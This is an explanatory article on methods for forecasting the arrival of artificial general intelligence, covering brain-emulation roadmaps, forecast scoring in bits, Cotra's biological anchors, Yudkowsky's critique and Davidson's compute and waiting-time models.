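# Forecasting the arrival of AI that does not work like the human mind

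## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is scored

Forecasting in artificial intelligence means estimating when machines will reach a stated level of ability, and how confident anyone can be in that estimate. Most long-range forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Forecasters have used surveys of researchers, prediction contests, trends in computing power and facts about the brain. The brain is the only general intelligence that anyone can examine. An engineer who copied it closely enough would have good reason to expect the copy to work, and could estimate roughly how much copying remained. But engineers may build AGI that works differently from the brain, in which case forecasters can learn much less from the brain about when AGI will arrive.

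In *Superintelligence* (2014, quoted in the 2016 blog post *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence*), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used flight and fire as analogies for whether machine intelligence would copy the human mind. Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but the first working aeroplanes did not flap their wings. People first mastered combustion, however, by copying natural fires. Bostrom thought it was still undecided whether machine intelligence would be more like flight or fire. Today's leading systems look more like the aeroplane, though how much more depends on what "unlike the human mind" means.

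### Three ways to be unlike a human mind

An AI can differ from the human mind in its origin, its workings or its profile of abilities. A difference in one does not guarantee a difference in the others.

Origin is the easiest to judge. Whole brain emulation is at one extreme, where technicians would scan a particular brain in detail and build a software model of it. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, require the model to be faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. De novo AI is at the other extreme, where people design a system from engineering and mathematical ideas without copying the structure of a brain. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, a post on an online forum, rightly says that this means inventing intelligence anew "to varying degrees". Bostrom, in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*,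 described a middle course in which programmers borrow a few principles from the brain and ignore the messy biology. A machine based on only a few key insights from the brain might turn out very unlike a person, as *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, points out.

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, belong well towards the de novo end. Each is an artificial neural network, made of many layers of simple units that add up weighted inputs and pass on the result. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well. The design borrows from biology, but its likeness to the brain is thin. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) grades models on a scale from "pure simulation" to "minimal brain emulation". Typical artificial networks sit at the bottom for cell types and timing,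 because they have one kind of neuron and do not model time. The essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues for a closer kinship, because the brain is itself a neural network and deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) is a reasonable if inexact way to put its learning methods onto a computer.

The same report distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the causes of those outputs. Its example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely invent a plausible one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

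How an AI works is harder to settle than how it originated, because two machines with different histories could still use similar methods. Researchers test for similarity to the brain by recording people's brain activity while they hear or read language, running the same words through a model, and fitting a formula that predicts the recordings from the model's internal activity. The prediction's accuracy is the model's "brain score". Larger models tend to score higher, according to the studies reviewed in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025). In one of those studies, accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling added about the same amount. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel (2025) also examined timing, in people who listened to ten hours of an audiobook. The models' early layers best matched early brain responses and the deeper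 layers best matched later ones, which suggests a similar order of processing. The pattern appeared in two different families of network, but whether it emerged depended on the model's size and on how much preceding text it could use.

That is the best evidence for a brain-like process, but it has a serious rival explanation. Brain and model may both keep track of what words mean, and a formula could use that overlap to predict brain activity from the model even if the two computed everything differently. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) supports this explanation with results from three languages. The match held across languages, layers and model designs. If nearly any layer of nearly any design predicts brain activity, a good prediction is weak evidence about which mechanism the brain uses. The findings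 do not quite contradict Raugel's, since the later work used fMRI, a scanning method too slow to show the order of events within a single word. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026), a review, also treats the similarity as functional and warns against inferring a shared mechanism from it.

The contrast is starkest in learning. A child picks up language by seeing and handling things and talking with other people, while developers train a language model mainly to predict text, using far more words than any child hears.

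A machine's profile of abilities is what it does well and badly, regardless of how it works inside. In another passage, quoted in the blog post *General artificial intelligences will be aliens*, Bostrom predicts that early AIs will have "very different profiles of cognitive strengths and weaknesses" from biological minds. Language models fit this prediction at least in part. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, but allows that many cognitive tasks may continue to require people. An uneven profile makes dates harder to state because machines might be able to do most human work decades before they can do all of it, and the hardest remaining task would set the later date. If machines improved at everything in step, the two dates would be close together.

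Language models are de novo in origin, partly brain-like in what they represent, and uneven in what they can do. They are the best test case available for the wider question, because people made forecasts about them and can now check many of the answers. They are also a relatively easy test, because anyone predicting the next language model can measure several earlier ones. Researchers dispute whether AGI needs a new paradigm, a basic way of building AI that nobody has yet discovered. If it does, forecasters will have no earlier versions to extrapolate from. Those who did badly on language models should then expect to do worse on AGI, and success on language models would be only weak evidence that they could forecast it.

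### Why the difference matters for dates

Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2008 that brain emulation has a well-defined goal that extrapolations of current technology might reach, whereas nobody has a clear metric of the distance to success for artificial intelligence. Emulation needs a way to scan a brain, a way to turn the scans into a model, and a computer able to run it. They proposed a roadmap for demonstrating the method, first in the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, then in insects or snails, then in mice, and finally in people. For each level of biological detail, a forecaster can work out the scan size, storage and computing power needed, and so estimate the earliest date at which enough resources would exist at a given price.

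Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues could measure the progress. The cost of reconstructing one neuron had fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Researchers had complete wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly brain. In mice, the largest dense reconstruction was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. In a human sample of similar size, people had fully checked only 104 neurons. At $100 each, reconstructing the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace than fish neurons.

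Emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, the finer chemistry makes no difference to what the brain does. If no such level exists, the project fails or becomes vastly larger. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed which biological details are necessary as an open question, and noted that the field has no standard test of whether an emulation is faithful. It is also uncertain how much warning there would be before human emulation. If computing power were the last piece to arrive, emulated worms and mice would probably come well before emulated people, but a late breakthrough in interpreting scans might allow a much quicker jump.

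The gap is wider for de novo AI, though not total. Genewein and colleagues split the problem into how much computation will be available and what that computation will achieve. They consider the first question fairly tractable and the second much harder. The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, but a forecaster can measure that growth without knowing how much computation AGI needs. Some forecasters estimate that amount with a biological anchor, a figure based on a brain, a human lifetime or evolution, even when they do not expect AGI to copy the brain.

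Whole brain emulation has clearer milestones than purpose-built AI, but it seems the less likely route. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. Specialists' opinions have differed by group. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey that asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Emulation was picked by 46% of respondents from conferences devoted to AGI and by none of those from the 100 most cited AI authors.

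### What a forecast states

A forecast must define its target before it can give a date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), defines AGI mainly as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Other forecasters use more demanding targets. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the report discusses, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to use. The two dates are 69 years apart, though newspapers might well describe both targets in the same words.

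A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes instead of naming one. Its median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The median doesn't show how widely the probabilities are spread, so two people who both answer "2047" may give probabilities for next year that differ by a factor of twenty.

When progress is invisible, it is often more natural to state a hazard rate, which is the probability that an event happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard of 5% a year, the chance that the event happens within *n* years is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% after ten years and passes one half in the fourteenth. If ten years pass without the event, the median is again in the fourteenth year from the new starting point. The predicted date is now ten years later, even though the forecaster's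 hazard rate has not changed. A forecast that is "always fourteen years away" may therefore be an honest report of a constant hazard.

Forecasters are calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be rainy. Checking calibration also takes many resolved questions, and AGI will arrive at most once. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

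Most of the questions that get settled are about benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets people compare models and check predictions. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release: the best models score so near the top that the test no longer distinguishes them. Test questions also leak into training data. A forecaster can therefore predict a score correctly but still misjudge the ability it was meant to measure.

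### Surprise, and how much of it to expect

To ask how badly an event caught forecasters out, it helps to have a unit. If a forecaster gave probability *p* to what then happened, the surprise in bits is

surprise = −log₂ *p*

An outcome with *p* = 1/2 brings 1 bit, the surprise of a coin landing heads. An outcome with *p* = 1/8 brings 3 bits, as much as three heads in a row, and a one-in-a-thousand event brings about 10. Each further bit halves the probability. An outcome that the forecaster had called impossible brings infinite surprise, which is a good reason never to say zero. The unit also compares people. If one forecaster gave an event 1/8 and another gave it 1/64, the second suffers 3 bits more, and the event favours the first forecaster's view by eight to one. (For jumps in technology there is another measure, the years of earlier progress that the jump covers at once.)

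A good forecaster does not expect a score of zero. The average surprise that a forecast implies, if its probabilities are right, is its entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

A forecast for AGI might give 1/2 to the years before 2035, 1/4 to 2035–2049, 1/8 to 2050–2099, and 1/8 to later or never. The four outcomes would bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits of surprise. Weighting each by its probability gives an expected surprise of 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375, or 1.75 bits. Even if every probability is exactly right, the forecaster has a one-in-four chance of a 3-bit surprise. A single surprise of that size is therefore poor evidence of a bad forecast, and a record of many forecasts is better evidence. Over twenty independent forecasts of the same shape, the expected total is 35 bits, with a standard deviation of about 3.7, so a total of 50 would be very hard to explain by bad luck.

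Short records also mislead in the other direction. Suppose that certain breakthroughs happen one time in eight, and compare a forecaster who says 1/8 with an overconfident one who says 1/64. The overconfident forecaster scores better whenever no breakthrough happens, with 0.02 bits of surprise against 0.19, but worse when one does, with 6 bits against 3. Over five independent questions, the chance of no breakthroughs is (7/8)⁵, so the overconfident forecaster will win slightly more than half of contests of that length.

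A score in bits depends on how finely the question divides the future. A belief spread evenly over fifty years has an entropy of 5.6 bits if the answer is a year and 2.3 bits if it is a decade, so scores can be compared fairly only on identical questions. Questions about AI are also seldom independent. One unexpected advance can raise results on a dozen benchmarks within a few months, so a forecaster who missed all twelve may have made only one mistake.

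## Models based on the brain's computing power

The oldest numerical method for forecasting when AGI will arrive compares computers with brains. A forecaster estimates how much computation a brain performs, extends the trend in computing power, and finds the year when computers will match the brain. This assumes that AGI, whatever its design, will need roughly as much computation as a brain. Most of the dispute over the method is about that assumption and which biological quantity to count.

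### Moravec and Kurzweil

The roboticist Hans Moravec used the method in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He started with the retina, the part of the brain whose computations researchers understood best, and scaled up to an estimate of about 10 trillion (10¹³) operations per second for the whole brain. He calculated that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The supercomputer forecast was close to the actual year, which Yudkowsky (2021) gives as 2008 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*.

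Readers disagree about when Moravec expected human-level AI to follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the method's best-known critic, wrote his essay as an imaginary dialogue in which Moravec promises it for about 2010. Several commenters on the essay objected. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, took Moravec to mean some time between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, cited a passage in the book about human equivalence in 40 years, which would be 2028. Gwern noted that by 1998 Moravec was dating cheap brain-scale computing to the 2020s and regarded it as a precondition for the research, which would still take time. The 2010 forecast failed, but it may not have been Moravec's, and the later forecasts could still prove correct.

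In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. His estimate is 2,000 times Moravec's. If computing power per dollar doubles every year and a half, this difference moves the forecast date by only about sixteen years, because 2,000 is about eleven doublings.

Both men estimated the computation needed to run a brain but left out the computation needed to produce one. This was natural in 1988, when programmers wrote a chess program by hand and ran it without a long training phase. Researchers came to expect that training a system would take thousands or billions of times more computation than running it only after deep learning became dominant. When supercomputers passed Moravec's threshold, nobody knew how to turn that much computation into a mind.

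### Cotra's Biological Anchors report

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, added the cost of training. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when someone could afford the computation to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. According to the research institute Epoch AI, her framework treats computation as a key bottleneck to progress. Her forecast combines estimates of how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, how fast better algorithms would reduce that amount, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how much developers would spend.

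For the first quantity, Cotra used six biological anchors. The simplest is the lifetime anchor, the computation a brain performs while growing up. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to mature, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only ten times the roughly 10²³ FLOP OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its leading language model of 2020. Cotra raised the figure by several orders of magnitude because machines seemed to learn much less efficiently than children, and she gave the result little weight.

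Three more anchors are based on a neural network about as powerful as a brain. Cotra's central figures were about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second that the network runs and about 10¹³ training examples. If each example lasted one second, training would take 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ FLOP. But some skills need longer examples. A trainer can tell within seconds whether a network has predicted the next word correctly, but may need months to tell whether it has managed a company well. Cotra therefore multiplied the total by a "horizon length", the time that the network must act before the trainer can tell whether a change to it has helped. With a horizon of one day, or roughly 10⁵ seconds, training would take 10³⁴ FLOP.

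The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, trained over long horizons. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons evolved, more than nine-tenths of which took place in nematode worms. Cotra put that computation at about 10²⁵ FLOP per second for about a billion years, or somewhat over 10⁴¹ FLOP in total.

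| Anchor | What it counts | Central estimate, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing to adulthood, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Genome-sized network, long examples | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of hours to weeks | 10³⁴ | 30% |
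| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of months to years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than all the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

Each anchor stood for a broad probability distribution, and Cotra combined these distributions using the weights. She also moved some probability away from the lowest amounts because, if so little computation were enough, someone would probably have succeeded already. The result gave a 50% chance that about 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough with 2020 methods, twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used.

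The other three quantities determine how quickly developers could close that gap. Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it hit 1% of the largest economy's output. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Effective compute is the physical computation multiplied by the algorithmic gain, which gives the amount developers would have needed to get the same result with 2020 methods.

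If effective compute grows by a constant factor *g* each year, the time needed to close a gap of *k* orders of magnitude is

years = *k* / log₁₀ *g*

Cotra's three rates add up to about 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3 doublings a year, so *g* is about 2.5. At that rate, growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes roughly 30 years, from 2020 to about 2050. Her full model has ceilings and changing rates that this calculation omits, but its median was close, at 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100.

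Closing the same gap takes 21.6 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold annual growth. The faster rate brings the date forward by about ten years without any new evidence about brains.

Cotra was least sure about how fast algorithms would improve. She wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", in a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The most recent needed 44 times less than AlexNet, which means the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate for two reasons. Researchers can tune their methods directly to a narrow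 benchmark, but they could not do that for a transformative model that did not yet exist. Such a model might also need advances on several problems at once, such as vision, language and movement.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach, no matter how carefully forecasters chose the anchor. He argued that the date of AGI depends on the available computing power, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a builder with that knowledge would need. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. A brain shows how much computation evolution's design uses, but a machine built on other principles will use computation differently and could need far more or far less.

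He drew an analogy with electrical power. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that chips and neurons use energy in very different ways. He thought comparing computation seemed more reasonable only because people know less about how brains and future machines use computation.

He also attacked the idea of effective compute, which treats better algorithms as equivalent to having more computation, with the gain doubling every two to three years. This implies that the methods of 2006 could reproduce the achievements of 2021 if given around fifty times as much computation. He thought this absurd. Past a certain size, the old methods stopped improving. In 2007 the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models because nobody knew a standard way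 to get better results by using much more computation on a single model.

Christiano commissioned a test comparing a 1995 world-champion chess program with a modern one, and reported the results in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay. Modern software could have won the 1995 championship with about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000. On that measure, hardware mattered more. But software seemed much more important for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old program could barely use the extra computation. So even for chess, there was no single exchange rate between algorithms and computation. A forecaster who measures the rate at a level of performance that machines reached long ago will probably underestimate how much computation better algorithms can replace at a harder level.

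Yudkowsky separately argued that Cotra's date was too late. If deep learning as it existed in 2020 would lead to AGI only in the 2050s, researchers would have thirty years and a strong incentive to find a more efficient approach, and he considered that long enough for major changes of paradigm. If no new paradigm appeared, it would probably be because deep learning had produced AGI early. In either case, he concluded, AGI would arrive before 2050.

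The argument is persuasive that the estimate is too late rather than too early, but it omits a third possibility, that deep learning is slow and its replacement takes even longer. It is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's first objection, because if brain-based estimates carry no information about the date, it is unclear how anyone could know that this one is too late. Yudkowsky raised this problem himself and conceded that it had some merit. He revised his position to say that the method reveals very little, and that he believed in earlier dates for other reasons.

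### Can the estimate serve as an upper bound?

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead Open Philanthropy, thought Yudkowsky had criticized the report for an assumption it did not make. In Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. Cotra had estimated when one expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable. By then, someone might well have built it by that route or a cheaper one, including one that resembled neither a brain nor deep learning. Karnofsky therefore treated the estimate as a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI would arrive.

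This answers part of the objection, because a machine that uses computation more efficiently than a brain would arrive sooner, which is consistent with an upper bound. Karnofsky also replied to the analogy with electrical power. He would have taken a forecast in watts seriously if AI performance had risen steadily with power use, if machines had begun to match insects when they used as much power as an insect, and if no better measure had been available. He thought computation met similar conditions.

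But the bound holds only if the expensive route works. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that its computation is affordable by year *t*, and let *q* be the probability that it succeeds once someone pays for it. If the two are independent,

P(AGI by year *t*) ≥ *q* × *F*(*t*)

*F* is one half in 2052, so a forecaster who is certain that the route works can put the chance of AGI by then at 50% or more. If *q* is 0.8, this lower bound falls to 40%, and it reaches 50% only when *F* has risen to 62.5%. If *q* is below one half, the lower bound never reaches 50%. Karnofsky thought that something not far from existing designs would probably work, given enough computation and decades of further innovation. Yudkowsky thought it probably would not, and suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up and trained in the same way, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined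 for GPT-4.

That suspicion now looks mistaken, although nobody has tested it in the form he gave it. Language models have improved greatly since 2021, and developers have changed the training as well as the scale, notably by rewarding models for solving problems and letting them work for longer before answering. But a person who treated Moravec's threshold of 10¹³ operations per second as an upper bound would have expected AGI soon after 2008. The hardware arrived, but *q* was close to zero because no one had a method that could use it.

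Cotra's evolution anchor counts only the computation inside nervous systems. Rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating an environment for the animals to live in, which could take many orders of magnitude more computation. If so, 10⁴¹ FLOP is not an upper bound on the computation needed to repeat evolution, and the fact that evolution produced intelligence may not make *q* safer.

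Its defenders also did not use 2052 strictly as an upper bound. Cotra treated it as a rough central estimate. She thought that possible routes needing less computation made the date too late, but that other obstacles, such as missing data or regulation, made it too early. Karnofsky's own median was about 2060, later than the supposed upper bound, because he thought that people who predict such a dramatic event bear a burden of proof. These judgements are defensible, but they made the published dates depend on more than the calculation.

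An upper bound also doesn't indicate how early AGI could arrive. A bound of 2052 is consistent with AGI in 2030 or in 2050. Karnofsky's interpretation makes the report harder to refute, but much less useful for predicting when AGI will arrive.

### Five years of data

Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept Cotra's concept of effective compute and added a feedback loop, in which AI systems that can do some research tasks help improve chips and algorithms, which leads to better AI systems. Davidson estimated the gap between AI that could do 20% of economically valuable tasks and AI that could do all of them at about four orders of magnitude of effective compute. If effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, crossing that gap would take ten years. With AI speeding up research and investors spending more, he expected it to take about three years, according to Astral Codex Ten's account, with significantly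 superhuman AI within a year after that. The feedback moved the median date from Cotra's early 2050s to 2043.

In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions behind Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements. Effective compute had been growing about twelvefold a year, while the model assumed roughly 2.5-fold. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, puts the growth at 10.7-fold, combining a 3.6-fold increase in physical computation with a threefold gain from algorithms. The model's largest single error was in algorithmic progress, which it assumed to be 30% a year when it was about 200%.

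Alexander then writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold. That figure is very unlikely to be right, because he gives the same number for Epoch's measure of physical computation alone, and because it would have put Cotra's median in the early 2040s. Crox found a rate of 2.5 in Davidson's model. Cotra's own inputs imply the same rate, and it leads to her published date.

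The correction changes how much of the error is due to the estimate of algorithmic progress. With a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, replacing only Cotra's algorithmic rate with Epoch's moves the date from about 2050 to 2036. Replacing only her rate for physical computation moves it to 2038, so the two mistakes mattered about equally. Correcting both gives about 2032. Alexander considers the forecasts of spending and prices impressively close, but modest errors in the same direction multiply, and neither forecaster had allowed for companies running their training for longer.

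Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress partly because her evidence showed too low a rate and partly because she adjusted that rate downward. In her image-recognition data, the computing power needed for a given result halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She reduced that to about 30%, which accounts for roughly a third of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from the data. Alexander's explanation is that measured progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones, where many remain. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. The chess comparison also supports his explanation.

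Epoch's rate is uncertain too. Epoch AI attributes the threefold annual saving to both better data and new training techniques. Crox noted that the estimate rests on limited data, and that some tricks help one model but not the next. Spending also can't keep growing indefinitely. Crox thought that physical growth could continue at its current pace until around 2030, after which a single company's data centres would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year until 2030 and 2.5-fold a year after that, it would take until 2034 to grow by the twelve orders of magnitude.

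Crox made two changes when he reran the model and got a date of 2030. He updated the growth rates with Epoch's data, which is often the only change mentioned, and he lowered the amount of computation that full automation would need from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³². He reached the lower figure by guessing that the systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and combining this with Davidson's estimate of how much more computation it would take to automate the rest.

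| Version of Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings in the interactive version | about 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |
| Both, averaged over scenarios with different rates and slowdowns | about 2030 |

Measured growth is the better-supported change, and it accounts for five or six of the ten years between 2040 and 2030. The other four or five years depend on the guess of 2.5%, which Crox admitted was hard to support with evidence. He considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible, and his slowest scenario ended in 2035.

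### Were the anchors right?

Alexander thinks the anchors worked well. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, would give almost the same date. He acknowledges that this may have been luck.

The cancelling shows that the result does not depend much on the weights, but not that the centre is in the right place, which nobody can check until someone builds the machine. The centre matters because, at Cotra's growth rate, each order of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by about two and a half years, and the thirteen between her lowest and highest anchors amount to 33 years. At 10.7-fold growth a year, each moves it by about one year, so a mistaken anchor shifts the date less. Crox's lower requirement brought the date forward by eight years at the old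 growth rates and by about six at the new ones.

Crox also used different evidence from Davidson, whose 10³⁶ was close to Cotra's brain-based median. He worked from what existing AI systems could do and how much computation they had used. By then there were capable systems to measure, so he could start from them instead of the brain. This partly supports Yudkowsky's earlier argument that the computation required depends on the methods of the day. It also suggests that the brain is most useful to forecasters when they have no better comparison, as was nearly the case in 2020.

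Of the individual anchors, only the lifetime anchor has been tested much. GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, over ten times the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10²⁴. It was not transformative in Cotra's sense, so she was right to adjust that figure upwards.

Alexander also claims there is evidence against the shortest-horizon anchor, because AI systems can already complete tasks that take people hours and are still not AGI. But Cotra's horizon was the length of a training example, not of a task that the finished system can do. Developers train language models largely on predicting the next word, which gives feedback almost at once, yet the resulting systems can work on much longer tasks. If that continues, the computation needed may be nearer to her short-horizon estimate of 10³² than to her overall median. Crox's figure is also close to 10³², though this may well be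 a coincidence.

Replies to the retrospective were more critical. One critic compared the report to a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation made by multiplying several guesses. If each of five guesses is wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. This doesn't help if one of the quantities has no connection to the question, and the critic thought that a figure that came mostly from nematodes should have made readers suspicious of the rest. This is a good objection to using evolution as a central estimate, but a weaker one to giving an extreme case a 10% weight.

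The same critic argued that the kind of change Yudkowsky expected had already happened. From about 2024, developers improved their models by letting them do more computation while answering. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times GPT-4's training computation, whereas earlier generations had each used a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander considers this a small change in the trend. A commenter partly agreed with him, because computation while answering soon costs more than hiring a person. Either way, the gain came from a quantity that Cotra's model did not include.

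Alexander estimates that her distribution gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as people in his circle now typically expect. If it does arrive that early, the surprise relative to her forecast will be more than 3.3 bits. However, comparing her forecast with newer ones, including a rerun that gives 2030, does not test it.

Cotra could have allowed for faster growth without knowing that it would happen. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo Research, criticised her model for using single values instead of distributions for quantities such as algorithmic progress. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 had kept the gap of twelve orders of magnitude, but given equal probability to annual growth of 2.5-fold, 5-fold and 10-fold. Those rates would have closed the gap in 30, 17 and 12 years respectively. The forecaster would therefore have given AGI a one in three chance of arriving by 2032,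 and its arrival then would bring only 1.6 bits of surprise. The tenfold case is easy to include in hindsight, but Cotra had written that there was "massive room for judgment" about the algorithmic rate, and a wider spread would have expressed that doubt in the forecast.

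## Models based on waiting times and counts of past insights

Forecasters who distrust comparisons with the brain can instead count the years that AI researchers have worked without producing AGI, the years since the last basic change of method, or the discoveries made so far. None of these counts requires a theory of how AGI will work, which is an advantage if AGI won't work like a human mind. But every such calculation depends heavily on at least one guessed number.

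### Seventy years without AGI

Two years before he published his feedback-loop model, Tom Davidson tried an approach that used much less information, in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting that most people treat as the start of AI research. Each year this person learns only how many people work on AI, how much computation they use, and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson asked what probability such a person should give to AGI by 2036. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

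He began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He treated each year as a trial with the same unknown probability of producing AGI, and assumed that every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2), as if the forecaster had also seen one success and one more failure. In 2020, after 64 years without AGI, the rule gave a probability of 1/66 for the next year and 20% for the period to 2036.

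Davidson thought 20% was too high because the same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on how long the forecaster assumes each trial lasts. It falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

His remedy was to let the forecaster choose the imaginary record. The first-trial probability, *ftp*, is the chance of success in the first year of research. The number of virtual successes, *v*, determines how firmly the forecaster holds to that chance as failures accumulate. Together they amount to an imaginary record of *v* successes in *v*/*ftp* trials. Adding *n* real failures gives

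P(AGI next year) = *v* / (*v*/*ftp* + *n*) = 1 / (1/*ftp* + *n*/*v*)

Davidson mostly used one virtual success, because he found the resulting updates reasonable. With one virtual success, a forecaster who starts with a 1/100 chance of success and then sees 100 failures lowers that chance to 1/200. With ten virtual successes it would fall only to 1/110, and with a tenth of one it would fall to 1/1100.

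With one virtual success, the formula becomes 1/(1/*ftp* + *n*). Davidson's central first-trial probability was 1/300, and the years from 1956 to 2026 make 70 failures, so the chance for the next year is 1/370, or 0.27%. If that year fails too, the chance for the year after is 1/371. The probability of ten more failures is therefore

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. That leaves a 2.6% chance of AGI within ten years, and a median wait of 369 years. Other first-trial probabilities give very different results:

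| First-trial probability | Chance next year | Chance within ten years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 1.4% | 12% | 71 years |
| 1/50 | 0.83% | 7.8% | 119 years |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% | 169 years |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% | 369 years |
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 1,069 years |

Seventy years of failure cut Laplace's estimate for a single year from 50% to 1.4%, but an estimate that started at 1/1000 falls only to 1/1070. Davidson concluded that the failure so far is a good reason to doubt very early dates, but not to dismiss AGI in the near future. Anyone who gives it a probability well below 5% must have thought, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

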